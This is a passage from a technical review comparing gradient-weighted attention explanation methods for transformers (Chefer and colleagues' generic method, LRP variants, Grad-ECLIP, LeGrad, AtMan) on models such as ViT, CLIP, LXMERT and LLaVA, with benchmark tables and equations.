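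Cohen and colleagues tested only image classifiers. On ViT they included Transformer attribution, rollout, Grad-CAM, raw attention and last-layer LRP, but not the generic method, so their results don't overturn any of its scores. The objection also doesn't apply in the same form to LXMERT and VisualBERT, because the 2021 test removed whole tokens and left no black patches. But removing tokens also creates unusual inputs, such as a question without its verb or a photograph reduced to four of its 36 regions.

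Perturbation tests can also overlook the direction of an effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, using only the token with the largest score. If the score is positive, removing that token should lower the model's confidence in its answer. If confidence rises instead, the explanation presented evidence against the answer as evidence for it, and they record a violation. They average over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros.

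This test did include the generic method, on LXMERT and VisualBERT. It had the lowest violation rate of the ten methods (nine explanation methods and a random baseline):

| Method | Violation rate | Confidence lost without the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generic method | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
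| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 |

The right-hand column shows the average result after removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The generic method also came first on the three other measures that Liu and colleagues used. Their study is the best independent support for the 2021 results because it covers two of the same models.

Even so, in about one case in five, the token that the generic method ranked highest made the model's answer less likely. Clipping each head separately makes such errors possible, as in the earlier example with "catch". Liu and colleagues found that these errors become more common as models get deeper. Multiplying attention by its gradient gave an error rate of only 0.069 on simpler attention models.

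Cohen and colleagues later reported that the violation test does not distinguish real explanations from random ones on image classifiers. Liu and colleagues' figures show the same for raw attention. But the generic method's rate of 0.212 is well below the random rate, so the test did distinguish it from chance on these two models.

### The dispute over LRP

Chefer and colleagues concluded from their results on VisualBERT and ViT that LRP is unnecessary, even for models that use only self-attention. Adding it to the generic method on LXMERT improved none of the four scores. Because LRP also takes a lot of work to implement, they recommended leaving it out.

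The tests covered one use of LRP, inside $\bar A$, where the gradients and clipping may remove most of what makes it distinctive. Whether LRP works better on its own, carried all the way down to the input, is a separate question, and the version available in 2021 did that badly.

A year later, Wolf was among the authors of a paper that repaired it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from a simple explanation method that multiplies each input by its gradient. They show that this method loses relevance in layer normalisation, an operation that rescales each state to a standard spread. If the values entering it have variance $\mathrm{Var}[x]$, then

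$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through. The reason is that making all the values larger by the same factor leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

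To fix this, they treat the divisor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. In code, this takes a few stop-gradient calls, followed by the ordinary product of input and gradient. This removes much of the practical case against LRP, because nobody has to rewrite the layers any more.

Ali and colleagues compared this version of LRP with the generic method on nine datasets of text and graphs. In one test, they started with an empty input, added the most relevant tokens first, and measured how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class rose. LRP did better on all nine datasets, scoring 0.908 against 0.821 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 0.948 against 0.426 on handwritten digits represented as graphs, where the generic method gave too much relevance to the background. Even the unrepaired product of input and gradient beat the generic method on six of the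 nine. LRP also did better on all nine when they removed the least relevant tokens first.

The second test ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, which puts the generic method at a disadvantage because it clips negative values to zero. LRP gives a large negative score to a word that counts strongly against the answer, so the test keeps that word until late. The generic method may score the same word near zero, so the test removes it early and the output shifts. Clipping does lose information, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism, that the generic method can assign only positive relevance and ignores evidence against the answer. It also objects that rollout-based methods produce checkerboard patterns in images and can't explain individual neurons.

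AttnLRP goes a step further than Ali and colleagues, who let no relevance pass through the softmax. It assigns relevance to the scores $x_i$ that enter the softmax by the rule

$$R_i^{\,l-1} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\,l} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\,l}\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight. The subtraction accounts for the competition between tokens that equation 5 ignores. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful explanations than existing methods on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers.

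Chefer and Wolf co-wrote *Revisiting LRP* (2025) with Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, building on AttnLRP. They call LRP-based techniques the most effective of those that use a model's internal structure, but argue that earlier versions missed the positional encoding, which tells a transformer where each token stands. When a model adds a position vector to a word's own vector, part of the relevance belongs to the position. Earlier methods discarded that part, and the new version adds it to the token's score. On the base size of DeiT, an image classifier similar to ViT, this improved the negative perturbation score for the predicted class from 52.19 to 54.97 and the positive one, where lower is better, from 10.78 to 9.92. On the smallest DeiT the positive score got worse, from 2.80 to 3.58.

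Bakish and colleagues don't compare the two approaches directly, so their results don't establish a reversal of the 2021 verdict. Their main experiments compare their method with AttnLRP, and they mention the generic method only in passing. They also tested language models and image classifiers, not models that combine text and images. Like the earlier work, their method discards negative contributions when it adds up the final scores. The two earlier papers provide more direct evidence against the generic method. Ali and colleagues tested it on text and graphs, and Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP outperforms rivals including a gradient-weighted rollout, which fits their description of the generic method.

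The outcome of such comparisons also depends on the measure used. *HiLRP* (2026), which covers 14 methods on 10 architectures, finds no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also finds that one common measure, faithfulness correlation, is indistinguishable from noise in every case where it is defined. *HiLRP* instead judges explanations by whether total relevance stays the same and by how well they agree with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to their average contribution. The first criterion suits LRP, which was designed to meet it, but the generic method's scores have no fixed total to preserve.

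## Use with CLIP and later models, and the methods that challenged it

Chefer, Gur and Wolf ran no experiments on CLIP for their paper, but they released a notebook that applies the generic method to it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture and a text match. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector $F_I$, a text encoder turns the text into a vector $F_T$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

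$$s = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}.$$

### Explaining a match between a picture and a text

The two encoders never attend to each other, so there is no co-attention to follow, and the self-attention rule (equation 6) runs separately in each. The text still affects the picture's relevance map, through the gradient. Differentiating the score with respect to the image vector gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_I} = \frac{1}{\|F_I\|}\left(\frac{F_T}{\|F_T\|} - s\,\frac{F_I}{\|F_I\|}\right),$$

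and backpropagation carries this into every attention map of the image encoder. For a photograph of a dog next to a car, the attention maps are the same whether the text is "dog" or "car", but the gradients differ.

The software library Towhee includes a version of the released code. In Zilliz's *Source code for towhee.models.visualization.clip_visualization* (2022), the procedure is as follows:

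1. Pair the picture with each text and compute the scores.
2. Backpropagate from the scores to the attention maps of both encoders.
3. In each encoder, start from the identity matrix and apply equations 5 and 6 layer by layer.
4. For the picture, read the [CLS] row and arrange its scores as a heatmap.
5. For the text, read the row of the end-of-text token, which supplies the text vector, and divide the scores by their total.

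Because of the division in step 5, the word scores always add up to one, even if the words had little effect on the match.

The method's text and image maps don't link individual words to image regions. For "a dog is playing with a frisbee", the method scores every word and every patch, but these scores don't show which patches matched "frisbee". To find those patches, a user has to run the method again with "frisbee" as the whole text.

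By default, step 3 also skips most of the network. The code's start-layer setting works as in InterpretDL and defaults to 11 for both encoders, so in a twelve-layer encoder only the last layer remains, and

$$R = I + \bar A^{(1)}.$$

The patch scores are then one row of $\bar A^{(1)}$, the last layer's attention weighted by its gradient, with no accumulation across layers. In a 24-layer encoder, the same default would cover the last 13 layers. InterpretDL has the same defaults for CLIP. A poor heatmap from either library is therefore weak evidence against the accumulation rule, because the library may not have applied it.

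Whether the missing layers would help depends on the encoder. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of layers used in a related method for CLIP. For pictures, the last layer alone worked best, and adding earlier layers made the result steadily worse, up to eight layers. For text, the last eight of the twelve layers worked best. If the same holds for the generic method, its default suits pictures but leaves out useful information about words. *SkipPLUS* and similar work on vision transformers also favour leaving out early layers, though only the first few.

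### Adoption in software and research

The original code repository, *transformer-mm-explainability*, had 847 stars and 110 forks on 12 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, although its code last changed in August 2023. Paul Hilders, Danilo de Goede and Piyush Bagad built an interactive CLIP demo for a University of Amsterdam course in June 2022. The copy on Hugging Face includes a warning that relevance scores can only estimate the model's real behaviour.

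In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review of 55 studies, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) began a citation search with the 2021 paper. They found 94 papers citing it in Web of Science on 17 December 2024, but the full number is probably higher because that database covers only part of the literature. The review found that attention-based techniques were the most common way of explaining multimodal models, but that researchers seldom evaluated their explanations systematically.

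Later papers use several names for the generic method, including GAME, GAE, GenAtt and CheferCAM. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) lists three other methods, TAM, BI and DIX, that also weight attention by its gradient.

Chefer and coauthors later used relevance maps to change how models behave. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) fine-tunes image classifiers so that relevance falls on the object instead of the background. *No Token Left Behind* (2022) uses relevance scores to stop CLIP from neglecting parts of a text when it guides image generation or classification. The accuracy of the maps matters more when they are used this way. If training rewards a model for a good map, the model might learn to produce one without changing what it relies on, so success has to be judged by its performance on new images.

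### Chatbots that take images

In LLaVA and similar models, a vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, and a language model processes these and the question's words as one sequence. Each of its attention maps covers both words and patches, as in VisualBERT, so equation 6 is enough. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. To explain a generated word, one takes the gradient of that word's score and reads the relevancy map's row for the position from which the model predicted it.

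*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive tool that does this for LLaVA-v1.5-7b, and also offers raw attention and a causal analysis. In one case, LLaVA says the door of a garbage truck in the picture is open or closed depending on how the question is phrased, and both "open" and "closed" have higher relevance to the question than to the picture. In another, LLaVA still names the colour of a man's shirt correctly when Stan and colleagues recolour the shirt or rephrase the question, and the answer has higher relevance to the picture.

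These cases are stronger evidence than heatmaps alone because changing the picture or the question directly tests what the maps suggest. But two chosen cases can't show how often the maps give the right warning. Words and patches share a row, so their scores are on a common scale, unlike in LXMERT. Even so, the result of comparing the question with the picture depends on whether one adds or averages the scores of hundreds of patches.

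For these cases, Stan and colleagues traced relevance only to the image features entering the language model, since LLaVA's training had left the vision encoder unchanged. The encoder has already mixed information between patches by that point, so a bright spot on the map doesn't necessarily mark the pixels that mattered.

A more recent application is *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which adapts gradient-weighted relevance to study how such models count objects.

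### The cost of storing the maps

Long inputs make the method expensive, because every attention map has one entry for each pair of tokens. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads, 2,000 tokens and 2 bytes per entry, the maps take

$$32 \times 32 \times 2000^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2\text{ GB},$$

and their gradients take as much again. The total is more than the 14 GB that the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters need at the same precision. With 4,000 tokens, it would be four times as large. Many models also run on fast attention code that never stores the full maps, so users have to switch that off first.

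A program can avoid part of this memory use. Backpropagation reaches one layer at a time, so the program can compute $\bar A$ as soon as a layer's gradients arrive, keep that single 8 MB map, and discard the gradients of the 32 heads. It must still store each layer's attention maps until backpropagation reaches that layer, unless it recomputes them.

In *AtMan*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) avoid backpropagation, which they report takes almost twice as much GPU memory as running the model. They multiply the attention scores for one input token by 0.1 before the softmax, in every layer and head, and measure how much less likely the model's output becomes. For example, when the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" lowers the probability of "fries" the most. For images, they suppress similar patches together because one object usually covers several patches.

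AtMan saves memory but needs a separate run for each token. Its suppression is also uneven, because multiplying by 0.1 lowers a positive score but raises a negative one towards zero. Deiseroth and colleagues report better results than gradient-based methods on several text and image-text benchmarks. They also point out that earlier work had tested the generic method only on classification tasks, not on generated text.

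### Weighting attention against the residual connection

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed balance between old relevance and attention in each update with a weight computed for each layer. To test this, they built CLIPmapper, which adds trained layers to CLIP's two encoders to combine text and image. It has a single-sequence version and a co-attention version.

On 10,000 held-out VQA questions, their method did better than the generic method when they masked words in order of relevance. For image patches, they claim an improvement only over rollout. They published these results as curves without numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

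Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of 0.5 for each side, which did worse on text than the computed weights. This supports adapting the weights, but the fixed version differs from the generic method. They rescale every row of $\bar A$ to add up to one, so a weight of 0.5 gives attention as much influence as the residual connection. In the generic method's equation 6, the entries of $\bar A$ are usually small, so the old relevance map dominates. Huang and colleagues' version also uses the same weight for every token in a layer, and they acknowledge that it takes more computing time.

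### Sparse attention and Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the attention weights. They found that CLIP's softmax gives almost all the weight to a few patches, so any method that multiplies by those weights will highlight a few scattered spots, even if other patches also contain useful information.

Their method, Grad-ECLIP, scores patch $i$ by

$$H_i = \Big(\lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)^+,$$

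where $o$ is the attention layer's output for [CLS], $v_i$ is the value of the patch, and $c$ runs over the entries of these vectors. The sum is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight on patch $i$, by the same derivation as for equation 5. Cui and Fan prove this and confirm it experimentally. If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, Grad-ECLIP would therefore be attention times gradient for a single head.

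Grad-ECLIP's main change is to compute $\lambda_i$ without the softmax. It rescales the matches between the [CLS] query and each patch's key so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three patches have matches of 10, 8 and 5. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, while Grad-ECLIP gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. The second patch therefore counts 60% as much as the first instead of 14%.

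Zhao and colleagues tested the methods by deleting pixels or words in order of relevance, or by inserting them into an empty input. The ImageNet scores are average classification accuracies. The COCO scores measure how often CLIP finds the right caption for a picture. The pointing test counts how often the highest-scoring point lies on the object.

| Test | Better score | Generic method | Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_i = 1$ | Grad-ECLIP |
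|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deleting pixels | lower | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.246 |
| ImageNet, inserting pixels | higher | 0.361 | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| COCO, deleting pixels | lower | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.155 |
| COCO, inserting pixels | higher | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.206 |
| COCO, deleting words | lower | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| COCO, inserting words | higher | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.254 |
| ImageNet, pointing | higher | 0.471 | 0.836 | 0.890 |

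On ImageNet, most of the improvement remains when $\lambda_i$ is 1 for every patch, which leaves only the gradient. So the softmax weights do seem to hurt there, but their replacement adds little. The replacement matters more on COCO, where the texts are whole captions. Without it, the insertion score for pixels is lower than the generic method's, and the word scores are about the same as the generic method's.

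A more serious problem with Grad-ECLIP is that it runs the explained layers with one attention head, using weights that CLIP learned for several. Zhao and colleagues do this to get clear maps. Cui and Fan tested the change on 10,000 images. CLIP's accuracy fell from 55.90% to 2.22% when they changed only the last layer of the image encoder, and to 31.29% when they changed the last eight layers of the text encoder. They conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains a different and much worse model.

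Cui and Fan had a stake in the comparison, since reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP, but their accuracy figures are still hard to dismiss. However, the deletion and insertion scores must come from the unaltered CLIP, because a model with 2% accuracy couldn't reach them. Grad-ECLIP's maps therefore help predict which pixels the unaltered CLIP depends on, even though the maps come from an altered computation.

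They also object to removing the softmax weights. In their view, the gradient indicates where more attention would help, while the attention weight indicates where the model attends. A map made mostly from gradients can look good even when the model performs badly, as it did for the altered CLIP. When they adjusted the attention map to raise the altered model's matching score, the product of attention and gradient also improved. This supports the combination in equation 5, though only with a few examples.

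### LeGrad and gradients without attention weights

*LeGrad*, published at ICCV in 2025, goes further and drops the attention weights entirely. According to the paper, some background tokens receive large attention weights regardless of the text, and the generic method's relevance maps highlight them as a result.

Equation 5 may not remove such tokens if the weights are uneven enough, even though their gradients are close to zero, according to the paper's supplement. For example, a background patch with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005, while an object patch with a weight of 0.002 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.001. Using the gradient alone ranks the object patch higher.

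LeGrad also differs in computing a separate score $s^l$ for each layer $l$, either by feeding that layer's token states to the model's final classifier or by comparing them with the text. It takes the gradient of each score with respect to the same layer's attention map, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the layers. Because it never multiplies maps from different layers, it doesn't trace paths between tokens.

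The supplement compares it with the generic method on a ViT trained for ImageNet classification and on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that uses an attentional pooler instead of a [CLS] token. The first four rows give results from perturbation tests for the predicted class, and the last row shows how well the maps overlap with named objects.

| Model and test | Better score | Generic method | LeGrad |
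|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, negative | higher | 54.68 | 54.72 |
| ViT, positive | lower | 17.30 | 15.20 |
| SigLIP, negative | higher | 47.12 | 50.08 |
| SigLIP, positive | lower | 22.35 | 18.48 |
| SigLIP, localisation | higher | 1.94 | 25.40 |

The large difference in localisation overstates the general gap. The 2021 paper has no rule for an attentional pooler, so the SigLIP result depends partly on how the LeGrad team adapted the generic method. Grad-CAM, the next best method there, reached only 6.97, so most methods failed on this task.

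Using all layers also improved LeGrad on CLIP-type models, but including earlier layers made Grad-ECLIP's image maps worse. LeGrad computes a new score at each layer, while Grad-ECLIP uses the final score throughout, so the value of early layers seems to depend on how a method uses them.

### Where the generic method still does well

On the ImageNet classifier, the generic method scores almost the same as LeGrad in the negative test, and both of its ViT scores are within 0.1 of those that Chefer, Gur and Wolf reported in 2021. In the later comparisons, it is weakest on CLIP-type models, where a few patches receive most of the attention.

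On COCO, Chefer's method had the highest insertion score for pixels of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested, although its lead over Grad-ECLIP was not statistically significant. It ranked second for scoring words. It took 0.023 seconds per picture, compared with 0.017 for Grad-ECLIP and more than 6 for RISE, which repeatedly masks parts of the picture.

The generic method's clearest remaining advantage is the range of models it covers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-ECLIP doesn't directly apply to models such as ALBEF, which add attention layers to combine image and text after encoding them. Equations 10 and 11 were designed for such layers, and the generic method can trace relevance through them without changing the model.
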